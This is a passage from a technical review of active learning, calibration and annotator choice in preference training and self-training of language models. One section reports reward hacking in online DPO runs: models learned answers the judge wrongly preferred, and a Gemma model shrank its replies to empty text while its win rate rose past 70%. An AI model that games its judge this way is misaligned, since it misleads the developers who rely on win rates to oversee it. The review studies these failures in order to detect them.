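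They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, $d$ unrelated pairs include one near-tie with a reward difference of $\epsilon$. A standard method needs a number of labels that grows like $d/\epsilon^2$, while theirs grows like $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, the standard method needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

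The proof assumes the goal is to get every pair right, including near-ties. A language model probably gains little from learning which of two almost equal responses is slightly better. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it. The other reward-model experiments leave this open too, because none went on to train a language model.

### Choosing pairs for DPO

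Melikidze and colleagues tested both uses of the labels by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on data from each selection rule. For each prompt, each rule chose two of the 30 models' responses, and a language model judged them. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference.

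| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

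Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for the reward model as noise. For DPO, the rules that select for uncertainty or for the best responses did worse than random choice. The two that select for a large gap in quality did much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat 60,000 chosen at random. Double reverse Thompson sampling beat random choice on all four benchmarks, though more than half of its lead came from the general preference benchmark, which a language model scores.

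However, the best DPO result, in the last row, came from a method that collects no labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Much of the benefit for DPO must therefore come from the contrast between the responses, whether or not anyone judges them.

Labels mattered more for the reward model, where the method without labels did far worse than random choice. It also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. The two rules that seek large gaps remained among the best with both algorithms, while random choice did well only with a lot of data.

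Such large gaps are easier to find among responses from 30 models of different sizes than among responses from one model. In self-training, the best and worst responses also become more alike with each round, so these rules would have smaller gaps to choose from.

### Active selection in online DPO

Oh and colleagues ran the comparison closest to self-training, in which a model trains on its own current responses. They used Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3 (1.7 billion), Gemma (2 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one specialised in safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5.

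Random and active selection both used fresh responses and the same number of labels, so they differed only in how the questions were chosen. Active selection used Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which combines high entropy with large margins. Oh and colleagues trained three models for each combination and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO.

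Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons in their tables, and active selection in the other 10. Random selection won all six comparisons that used GPT-5 judges. For example, with the full GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5 reached a win rate of 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection, so active selection did not improve on the starting model.

Active selection beat random selection by more than 3 percentage points in five comparisons. In all five, the random runs varied widely, and models trained on randomly chosen questions had lost an average of more than 9 points of accuracy on general benchmarks. The advantage seems to come from occasional random runs that went badly wrong.

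### Collapse behind a rising win rate

The table shows the clearest such cases, which involved Gemma, and two cases with a different outcome. "Ability" is the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard benchmarks.

| Model, judge and task | Random: win rate | Random: ability | Active: win rate | Active: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Beaver, harmlessness | 54.9% | −9.6 | 75.9% | +0.1 |
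| Gemma, DeBERTa, harmlessness | 78.9% | −12.4 | 97.4% | −0.4 |
| Gemma, Skywork, instructions | 53.0% | −9.6 | 56.0% | −9.4 |
| Llama, DeBERTa, instructions | 80.7% | +1.1 | 43.9% | −9.4 |

In the second row, the models trained on randomly chosen questions won 79% of comparisons but lost 12 points of accuracy. This is possible because the same judge supplied the training labels and measured the win rate, so a model that learned to give answers the judge wrongly preferred scored well.

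In one Gemma run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had passed 70%. An empty response contains nothing harmful, which may be why the judge, which specialises in safety, preferred it. A Llama model trained with DeBERTa failed differently, answering a question about what naphthalene does with a statement that an election had not been rigged.

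Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may protect fragile models from such collapses. The first two rows support this, but the last two do not. Average ability fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 settings with random selection and in three with active selection. The spread of the results suggests that, in these settings, typically one run out of three failed. If so, about six of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and about three of 81 with active selection, a difference that chance could easily produce.

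Developers can guard against collapse more directly by tracking response length and accuracy on a few benchmarks, which would have exposed these failures early regardless of how the program chose its questions.

### What choosing costs

Oh and colleagues measured a twentyfold increase in running time, from 9 to 181 seconds per cycle. They consider this hard to justify, and it certainly is if a program supplies the labels and selection brings no gain.

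The extra computing time matters less if people supply the labels. If the processor costs 4 dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per cycle. Gleave and Irving assume that a person takes five minutes to compare two summaries, which costs 1.25 dollars at 15 dollars an hour. At these rates, a selection rule that saved one such label per cycle would save more than the extra computing costs.

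Other rules need less computation. Shen and colleagues score pairs with a small network that takes minutes to retrain on 10,000 labels. The ensemble used by Asghari and colleagues added less than 5% to the size of the reward model, and they generated 16 responses per prompt whether they chose pairs with the ensemble or at random. Melikidze and colleagues needed more computation up front because they generated 30 responses for each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total. They also collected the judge's scores for all the prompts in advance, so their experiments show how many labels a developer could save but did not reduce the number they collected.

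### Why the results differ

The amount of choice available seems to explain part of the disagreement.

| Experiment | What the program chose from | Who supplied the labels | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | 1,000 solutions per problem | Large reward model | About 2.6 times as efficient |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 responses per prompt | Language model | At least 6 times as efficient for DPO, with the best rules |
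| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses per prompt | Reward model | Better |
| Shen and colleagues | Pairs from 10 responses per prompt | Reward models | Better with D-optimal design |
| Melo and colleagues | Ready-made pairs | People, recorded earlier | 1.5 to 3.1 times as efficient |
| Gleave and Irving | 16 ready-made pairs at a time | People, recorded earlier | No gain |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, with two responses each | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

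The larger gains mostly came from choosing among many responses to the same prompt, though the experiments differ in many other ways. This may be because a larger pool contains pairs that differ more in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best and worst of 30 responses differ on average by about 3.6 times as much as two random ones. With only two responses per prompt, the program can choose which prompts to ask about, but each prompt has only one pair to compare.

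The selection rule matters as much as the pool. Melikidze and colleagues tested every rule on the same responses, and some did much worse than random selection while others did much better. The best rule also depends on what the labels are for. InfoMax was slightly better than random for the reward model but worse for DPO, which learns little from two similar responses. When CoAct was run without the labels it generates itself, its queries did no better than random ones on competition mathematics.

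People sometimes disagree about which label is right, a difficulty that most of these tests leave out. Gleave and Irving suspect that selecting pairs by closeness to 50% failed in their experiment because it favoured pairs on which people disagree. Even with a better judge, selection may not help, as in the six losses with GPT-5 judges.

As another explanation, Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-trained modern base model may need only a little steering, which random examples provide. That may be true of their task, but model strength alone can't explain the pattern. Melo and colleagues saved about a third of the labels with models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters, and Melikidze and colleagues found large gains with a model of 8 billion.

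The effect of the labelling budget depends on whether the pool is fixed. In a fixed pool, random choice must eventually catch up, because both methods end with the same labels once everything is labelled. When Lightman and colleagues labelled 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, the result fell slightly below the trend, probably because the selector was running out of varied solutions. Random choice need not catch up if the model keeps generating new responses, because the pool never runs out.

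Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Defenders of active selection can raise both limits in reply, but the first is the stronger objection. Shen and colleagues also got unstable results from choosing the largest predicted differences in reward, which is half of the rule that Oh and colleagues tested, while D-optimal design did well. The negative result is therefore evidence against one popular method, and the better-performing rules remain untested in that setting.

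Model size could affect the result in either direction, because a larger model might need even less steering. Asghari and colleagues found a benefit in online training at 9 billion parameters, but they changed the rule, the judge and the training algorithm as well as the size. None of these experiments compared D-optimal design or an ensemble with random choice in online DPO using human labels, the comparison a developer of a self-training model would most need.

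## Whether asking humans improves calibration

Human labels can make a model more accurate while leaving it poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Most comparisons of active and random selection measured accuracy or win rates, so they provide little evidence about whether querying people also improves calibration, which has to be assessed with different measures.

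### Two measures of calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k \rvert$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

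$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE | Contribution to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.085 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 68% | 0.08 | 0.210 |

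In the top row, each of the 40 right answers adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each of the 10 wrong ones adds 0.81. The total is 8.5, or 0.085 after dividing by 100.

Suppose another model also gets 68 answers right but assigns 68% confidence to every answer, right or wrong. Its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is 0.218, slightly worse than the first model's. The first model is overconfident, but its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination, and ECE does not measure it.

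Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence in all its answers. This does little for discrimination, the model's ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, because the ranking of answers by confidence usually stays the same.

### Confidence in answers and in preferences

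Training can improve a language model's calibration about which answers are correct while worsening a reward model's calibration about what people prefer, or the reverse. A language model's confidence in an answer should match how often that answer is correct. This confidence might be the probability it gives to option B on a multiple-choice question, or the share of its solutions to a math problem that give 150 as the answer. A reward model's confidence is the probability it assigns to people preferring one response to another, which should match how often they choose that response.

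DPO can make a model overconfident even when it fits human preferences accurately. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B, and the model is equally likely to write either before training. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO fits this preference only once the model is more than 20,000 times as likely to write A as B. The preference implied by its rewards is then perfectly calibrated, but the model almost never writes B. Xie and colleagues attribute DPO's overconfidence to fitting the probabilities of preferences rather than those of outputs. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same effect leads the model to put nearly all its probability on one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that option is correct.

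Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a right answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it 51% or 99% confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests subtracting a penalty equal to the distance between confidence and outcome, $|c - o|$, but this would encourage overconfidence. If the model is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c$, which is smallest at 100% confidence. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, moves the minimum to 70%. Either penalty requires knowing whether the answer is right, so tasks without an answer key would need human labels.

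More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% for a Qwen model that judged 69.6% of test cases correctly, and 5.2% for a specially trained reward model that judged 90.9% correctly. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found the same tendency across models on a public benchmark, with exceptions.

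A reward model's miscalibration also affects the language model trained on its scores. *SWE-RM* (2025) derives the effect for a reward model whose score is meant to be the probability that a response is good. If responses scoring 0.9 are good only 60% of the time, training gives them 0.3 too much credit. Training may also reward a language model for sounding confident rather than for being good. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that reward models give higher scores to responses that express high confidence.

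### How self-training changes confidence

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured how a model's confidence changes when nobody supplies labels. They had a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers without voting or filtering, and repeated this for five rounds. They tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

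The original model was right on 57.3% of the test questions with an average confidence of 96.3%, so almost any change that made it less confident would have lowered its expected calibration error (ECE). Sumit and colleagues therefore found the temperature that calibrated the original model, applied it to the later versions, and measured how far confidence moved away from accuracy.

After five rounds, accuracy had barely changed, at 56.7%, but average confidence exceeded it by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy among the most confident fifth of the answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, as wrong answers rose from 16 to 24 out of 120. Selection by uncertainty would send these confident answers to people last.

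Overconfidence is not an inevitable result of training on one's own outputs. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution $p$, the average update is zero:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

When a model trains on its own answers, common answers appear more often, but each rare answer changes the model more, and the two effects cancel. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the sharpening to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling setting that cut off unlikely words. In one run with both removed, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat. Majority voting upsets this balance far more because it rewards only the most common answer. Models trained on majority votes should therefore become overconfident even if they train on each answer once.

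Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found rising overconfidence in a different kind of loop, where two models repeatedly criticised and revised their answers with their parameters fixed. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction improved one model's calibration and worsened the other's. They also compared calibrating once before the loop, once after it, and in every round, but the paper's abstract and introduction differ on which worked best, so it is little help in choosing between them.

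### Recalibration without labels

Much of this overconfidence can be corrected without asking anyone. In each round, Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature that made the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions match that of the calibrated original. For all but one training method, this brought ECE within 0.01 of the value they got by fitting the temperature to correct answers. They needed correct answers once, to calibrate the original model. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, reduced ECE by 56% to 78% in four small models without any labels.

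These methods can lower a model's confidence to a sensible level, but they have limited ability to identify which answers are wrong. If five of eight solutions to the coat question end in the wrong answer, 144, and five of eight solutions to another question end in the correct answer, the two votes look the same. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in such votes. One is chance, because another eight solutions might produce a different winner. The other is that the model's most common answer may be wrong however many solutions it writes, and in general nobody can detect this without outside information.

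Human labels help calibration most when they improve discrimination, the model's ability to give correct outputs higher confidence than incorrect ones. Temperature scaling can't improve discrimination, but it is a cheaper way to lower average confidence if that is all a developer wants.

### Adding correct answers

Outside answers do not always improve calibration. In another experiment, Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers in each round with reference answers from the trivia datasets. The model became underconfident, with average confidence 19.0 points below accuracy, and its discrimination did not improve significantly. ECE fell by 0.072 when measured without the initial calibration, which would have made the experiment look successful. Training on each self-made answer once instead of twice kept average confidence within 2 points of accuracy and needed no outside answers.

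Xiao and colleagues had more success by adding correct answers after preference training instead of during self-training. They fine-tuned preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, which reduced ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. The models became much less confident in wrong answers and slightly more confident in right ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can no longer be perfectly calibrated once fine-tuning pushes its accuracy past a certain point, and they added a calibration term to the training loss for such cases.

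Both experiments used labels from existing datasets, and neither selected questions by the model's uncertainty. They show that correct answers can change calibration a great deal, but they do not show whether active learning would improve it.

### Active and random labels compared

The best evidence with human labels concerns reward models. Gleave and Irving compared the predictions of their reward models with recorded human judgements of summaries. When a model gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people chose it about 70% of the time. Calibration improved with model size, from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and with the number of training labels.

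This supports collecting more human labels, but not actively selecting which pairs to label, because Gleave and Irving compared active and random selection only on accuracy. Their results also show that a well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily identify the most useful pairs to label. Its predictions were well calibrated, yet choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% did no better than choosing at random.

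Zhou and Biyik measured calibration under active and random question selection for five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. They trained small networks on comparisons of simulated movements, starting with 8 labels and adding 60 more. A program generated the labels from the task's true reward, with some deliberate errors. Their own method had the lowest expected calibration error of the five, while an ensemble with active selection had the lowest Brier score.

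The paper plots the active and random versions side by side but gives no numbers for the differences in ECE or Brier score. The plots cover only one simulated walking task, with three runs per method. That is too little evidence to say whether choosing the questions improved calibration, even for small control tasks.

Zhou and Biyik ran a larger test that measured log-likelihood, the average log of the probability that the reward model gave to the correct label. Like the Brier score, log-likelihood combines accuracy with calibration and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The table summarizes the results over training on 12 tasks, with 12 runs each. Positive numbers mean that active selection did better.

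| How the method represents uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve around the trained parameters | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's subspace method | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods when it used expected information gain. The two best methods gained nothing from active selection when it used two simpler acquisition functions. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the program's labels with labels from crowdworkers, no method had better log-likelihood with active selection than with random selection. They suspect that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which none of the five methods could represent.

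*Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) studies models that classify images by matching them to text. It reports that its method gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than entropy-based selection in every labelling round. The method also added a calibration term to the training loss, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of examples alone.

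### When the labelled questions are not typical

Active learning can make calibration worse, because it selects unusual questions for labeling. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence. It is right on 95% of the 900 easy questions and 55% of the 100 hard ones, for a total of 855 + 55 = 910 right answers. Its overall accuracy is 91%, so it is almost perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the acquisition function picks the 100 hard questions, perhaps because an ensemble disagrees about them, and people label only those. The developers see that the model is right on 55% of these and lower its confidence to 55% on all questions. The model is now underconfident by 36 points. The table compares this with other corrections.

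| Confidence after correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question (no correction) | 0.01 | 0.082 |
| 55% on every question | 0.36 | 0.212 |
| 91% on every question | 0 | 0.082 |
| 95% on easy questions, 55% on hard ones | 0 | 0.068 |

The labels on hard questions show how confident the model should be on those questions, which is how the last correction uses them. The mistake was to adjust confidence on easy questions in the same way. Because all 1,000 answers in the first row fall into the same bin, the ECE is only 1 point even though the model is overconfident by 35 points on the hard questions.

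### Reweighting the labels

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) showed how to correct for the bias from selecting questions by giving each question less weight the more likely the program was to choose it.

Suppose people label 50 of the 100 hard questions and 50 of the 900 easy ones. Accuracy on the labelled questions is about 75%, far below the true 91%. Each labelled hard question represents 2 questions, and each labelled easy one represents 18. With those weights, the estimate becomes

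$$\frac{2 \times 27.5 + 18 \times 47.5}{1000} = 0.91$$

where 27.5 and 47.5 are the expected numbers of right answers. The standard error is about 3 points, the same as for 100 labels drawn at random, although half the budget went to hard questions.

In active learning, the program usually picks questions one after another, and the chances change as the pool shrinks. For a pool of $N$ questions and a budget of $M$ labels, Farquhar and colleagues give the $m$-th label the weight

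$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the program picked that question at that step. If every remaining question was equally likely, the weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, a question picked first with ten times the average probability gets a weight of 0.19, and one with half the average probability gets 1.90.

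The correction works fully only if every question has some chance of being selected. Most acquisition functions in this field select only the highest-scoring questions, so a confident error is never selected, and weighting cannot make up for its missing label. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into probabilities or sometimes picking a question at random.

If the program picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the highest-scoring item, about 10 of 100 labels come from random picks. The formula gives those 10 about 95% of the total weight. The other 90 may be excellent for training, but they contribute almost nothing to an estimate of overall accuracy.

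Reweighting is less useful for training the model itself. Farquhar and colleagues found that it improved linear regression but made small neural networks for image recognition slightly worse. They attribute this to overfitting, which makes a flexible network's errors look smaller on the training examples than they really are. Choosing hard examples makes the errors look larger, which partly offsets the effect of overfitting, and reweighting removes that offset. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) gives the same explanation for why reweighting may not help.

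Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights when evaluating a trained model, since overfitting is no longer a concern. Fitting a temperature is probably closer to evaluation than to training a network, because adjusting a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

### Random audit samples

A simpler solution is to set aside part of the budget for questions drawn at random and keep those labels out of training. These labels need no weights, and they include confident answers in the right proportion. The current model should answer the questions again in each round, because its confidence changes as it trains.

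A small audit can find only large errors. With 100 random labels and a true accuracy of 91%, the estimate will usually fall within 6 points of the truth, which is close enough to detect the 36-point error in the example. Sumit and colleagues measured overconfidence of only 4.9 points after five rounds, at an accuracy of about 57%. Reliably detecting a gap of that size takes roughly 800 random labels, and CoAct's entire budget was 300 labels per round.

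ECE is also a poor measure for a small audit. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and 100 labels fall into ten bins of ten. Chance alone then produces an ECE of about 0.1. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy avoids this problem, though it can miss errors that cancel between groups. A developer could pool audits from several rounds to get more labels, but this assumes that calibration has not changed between rounds.

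### Why a high correlation is not calibration

Xu and colleagues found that, for the Llama model trained with CoAct, the correlation between vote share and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.87 after the first round to 0.97 after the fourth. This might seem to show that CoAct improves calibration.

A correlation shows whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose a model answers three equal-sized groups of questions, with vote shares of 50%, 75% and 100% and accuracies of 10%, 35% and 60%. The correlation is 1, but the vote share exceeds accuracy by 40 percentage points in every group.

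Xu and colleagues' own results suggest that something like this happened on their harder tests. After four rounds, the correlation was 0.98 on competition mathematics, where the model's accuracy was 14.5%. A calibrated vote share would average about the same as the accuracy of the winning answers. With eight solutions, the winning answer's share is at least 12.5%, so an average near 14.5% would mean that the eight solutions to almost every question all ended in different answers. The required share would be higher if voting raised accuracy well above that of single answers, but the gap between vote share and accuracy is probably still large. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

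The rising correlation suggests better discrimination, which helps in deciding which self-made labels to trust. But the improvement can't be credited to the oracle's labels, because Xu and colleagues did not report the same correlation for random queries or for self-training without an oracle. The average vote share also rose in every round, but self-training by voting would produce that rise even without an oracle.

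### When overconfidence stops the questions

Most acquisition functions use the model's confidence to choose which examples humans label, so poor calibration can keep the model from getting the labels that would correct it. Active DPO, for example, sends a pair of responses to human annotators only if the margin between their implicit rewards is below 1.5. Suppose training doubles every margin without changing which responses the model prefers. A pair with a margin of 0.9, which implies a 71% preference, would then have a margin of 1.8, which implies 86%. Active DPO would no longer send that pair to annotators, although the model's preferences are no more accurate.

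A fixed budget avoids part of this problem. If the program always sends the 100 pairs with the smallest margins, doubling every margin leaves the order unchanged, so people see the same pairs. Overconfidence then does harm only when it also affects discrimination, as it did among the surest answers in Sumit and colleagues' experiment. Wrong answers that rise in the confidence ranking are less likely to be sent for labelling.

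A classifier's confidence can be unreliable even before self-training begins. Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, point out that it is least reliable in the early rounds, when the classifier has been trained on few labels and good questions would improve it most. On medical abstracts, choosing sentences to label by the entropy of the classifier's predictions gave the lowest accuracy of the six methods they tested, including random choice. They got better results by ignoring the classifier's confidence at first and choosing varied sentences whose words were hard for the underlying language model to predict.

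*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) proposes an acquisition function that estimates the model's calibration error on each unlabelled example. It selects the examples with the largest estimated errors for labelling first, and uses the model's uncertainty only to break ties. But the estimates depend on labels already collected. If those labels all came from questions where the model was unsure, they provide little evidence about its calibration on questions where it is sure.

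Asking humans to label randomly chosen answers can reveal a model's confident errors, because the selection does not depend on the model's confidence. If one kind of confident error affects 5% of the answers, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example.

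## Who answers: human annotators and AI stand-ins

In most experiments on active learning for self-training, no person answered the model's queries. The table groups the main experiments by label source.

| Source of the labels | Experiments | What the labels judged |
|---|---|---|
| People, during training or use | Christiano and colleagues (some runs), Hancock and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 | Clips of behaviour, chatbot replies |
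| People, recorded earlier | Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, Zhou and Biyik (one test) | Summaries, simulated movements |
| An answer key | CARE | Mathematics, logic puzzles |
| A simulated reward | Christiano and colleagues (other runs), Zhou and Biyik (main tests) | Video games, simulated robots |
| A reward model | Asghari and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues, Oh and colleagues (some runs) | Chatbot replies, mathematical solutions |
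| Another language model | Muldrew and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, Oh and colleagues (other runs), CoAct (with an answer key) | Chatbot replies, summaries, mathematics |

None of the experiments in the first row compared chosen questions with random ones while people were answering. Christiano and colleagues made that comparison with a program as the oracle, and the comparisons in the second row used labels people had given earlier. Unlike looking up an old label, asking a person takes time and money and sometimes produces no answer.

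### A strong model without the answer key

To test how much CoAct depended on reference answers, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge without them in some runs. Over four rounds of training, the results were similar with and without the reference answers on all three sets of problems. The researchers concluded that powerful language models can effectively substitute for human annotators.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because every problem had an objective answer, a limitation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-5 could probably work out most of the answers itself. The reference also helps little when both solutions are wrong, because GPT-5 then has to compare their reasoning with or without it. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with human annotators, because no person labelled anything in either set of runs.

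The right label for a birthday poem or job advice depends on what people want. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how often language models working alone agreed with human-verified preference labels. The models agreed on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, where guessing would give 50%.

### Questions on which people disagree

Standard active learning assumes that each example has one true label, that the oracle always gives it, and that every label costs the same. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) argues that these assumptions often fail for language. Annotators may disagree because someone made a mistake or because several answers are reasonable, and both can happen on the same example. Gruber and colleagues call the second kind of disagreement human label variation.

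An acquisition function that favours high entropy tends to select questions on which people disagree, and more labels may not settle them. If 90% of people prefer response A, a vote among three people picks A 97% of the time. If only 55% prefer A, a vote needs about 270 people to pick A 95% of the time. Even then, recording A as the winner hides that almost half prefer B.

A developer can keep that information by training on the share of votes. If a share $s$ of people prefer A, and $d$ is the model's reward for A minus its reward for B, the loss is

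$$\mathcal{L} = -s\log\sigma(d) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = s$. With seven votes for A and three for B, the best $d$ is 0.85, which implies a 70% preference for A. If the developer records only that A won, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, which pushes the model towards certainty. But with ten votes per pair, a budget of 300 labels would cover only 30 pairs, and each estimated share would still have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

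Gruber and colleagues describe a method by Baumler and others that tries to avoid requesting labels for cases of ordinary disagreement between annotators. A separate model predicts the entropy of the annotators' labels, and the method selects examples where this differs most from the entropy of the main model's prediction. If the main model gives two labels equal probability and annotators are evenly split, the difference is zero. If 95% of annotators would agree instead, the difference is 0.71 bits, so the method is likely to select the example. But if the main model gives A a probability of 95% and 95% of annotators prefer B, the difference is zero again, and the method misses a confident error.

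When people disagree, it also matters who gives the label. Gruber and colleagues describe one method that chooses the annotator along with the example, and another that tries to represent a range of annotators' perspectives.

Zhou and Biyik's test with crowdworkers' labels shows how hard disagreement can be to model. In their main tests, a program generated labels using the same Bradley-Terry rule that the reward models assumed, and about 5% to 15% of the labels were wrong. With the crowdworkers' labels, active selection lost its advantage, and none of the five methods predicted the labels well.

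The labels may have been hard to predict because the crowdworkers had different preferences. Suppose half of them prefer fast walking, with a reward difference of 2, and the other half prefer slow walking just as strongly. Each person's choice is then predictable 88% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's labels learns a difference of zero and gives each option a 50% chance. An ensemble has the same problem, because every member learns from both groups. Careless labelling could also have made the labels hard to predict.

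### Fallible, costly and reluctant annotators

Proactive learning, which Donmez and Carbonell introduced in 2008, extends active learning to several imperfect annotators, who may make mistakes, charge different prices or decline to answer. The program chooses a question and an annotator together, aiming to get the most value from a fixed budget.

A simple version scores each combination by

$$\frac{V\,a\,(1-2e)^2}{c}$$

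where $V$ is the value of a correct label, $a$ is the chance that the annotator answers, $e$ is the annotator's error rate and $c$ is the price. The factor $(1-2e)^2$ is the rough weight of a noisy label from the earlier discussion of mixed labels. The table gives made-up figures for two annotators, assuming that a correct label has a value of 1 and that the developer pays even when there is no answer.

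| Question | Annotator | Answers | Error rate | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which summary is clearer? | Crowdworker | 95% | 20% | $0.25 | 1.37 |
| Which summary is clearer? | Tax adviser | 95% | 10% | $5 | 0.12 |
| Which tax answer is better? | Crowdworker | 60% | 45% | $0.25 | 0.02 |
| Which tax answer is better? | Tax adviser | 95% | 5% | $5 | 0.15 |

The crowdworker is the better choice for the summaries, and the adviser for the tax question. In practice the developer first has to estimate the error rates, for example by including some questions with known answers.

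Refusals also change which questions end up with labels. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs that their annotators could not decide. Selection by uncertainty tends to send people the ambiguous pairs instead. If annotators can't decide 40% of the time, 300 questions produce only 180 labels.

### Several labels on one pair or one label on several

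Gruber and colleagues point out that standard acquisition functions ignore the option of labelling an example more than once. Repeat labels reduce mistakes but leave fewer labels for other examples. Suppose a developer can afford 300 labels, and each person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. If three people vote on a pair, the majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time.

The table compares three ways to spend the budget. The first two replace the model's label with the human one. The third gets a second person's label only when the first person disagrees with the model, and changes the model's label only if both people disagree with it. The figures are the expected number of errors removed, minus any that people introduce.

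| Use of 300 labels | 10% of self-made labels wrong | 20% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label on each of 300 pairs | −30 | 0 | 90 |
| Three labels on each of 100 pairs | 0 | 10 | 40 |
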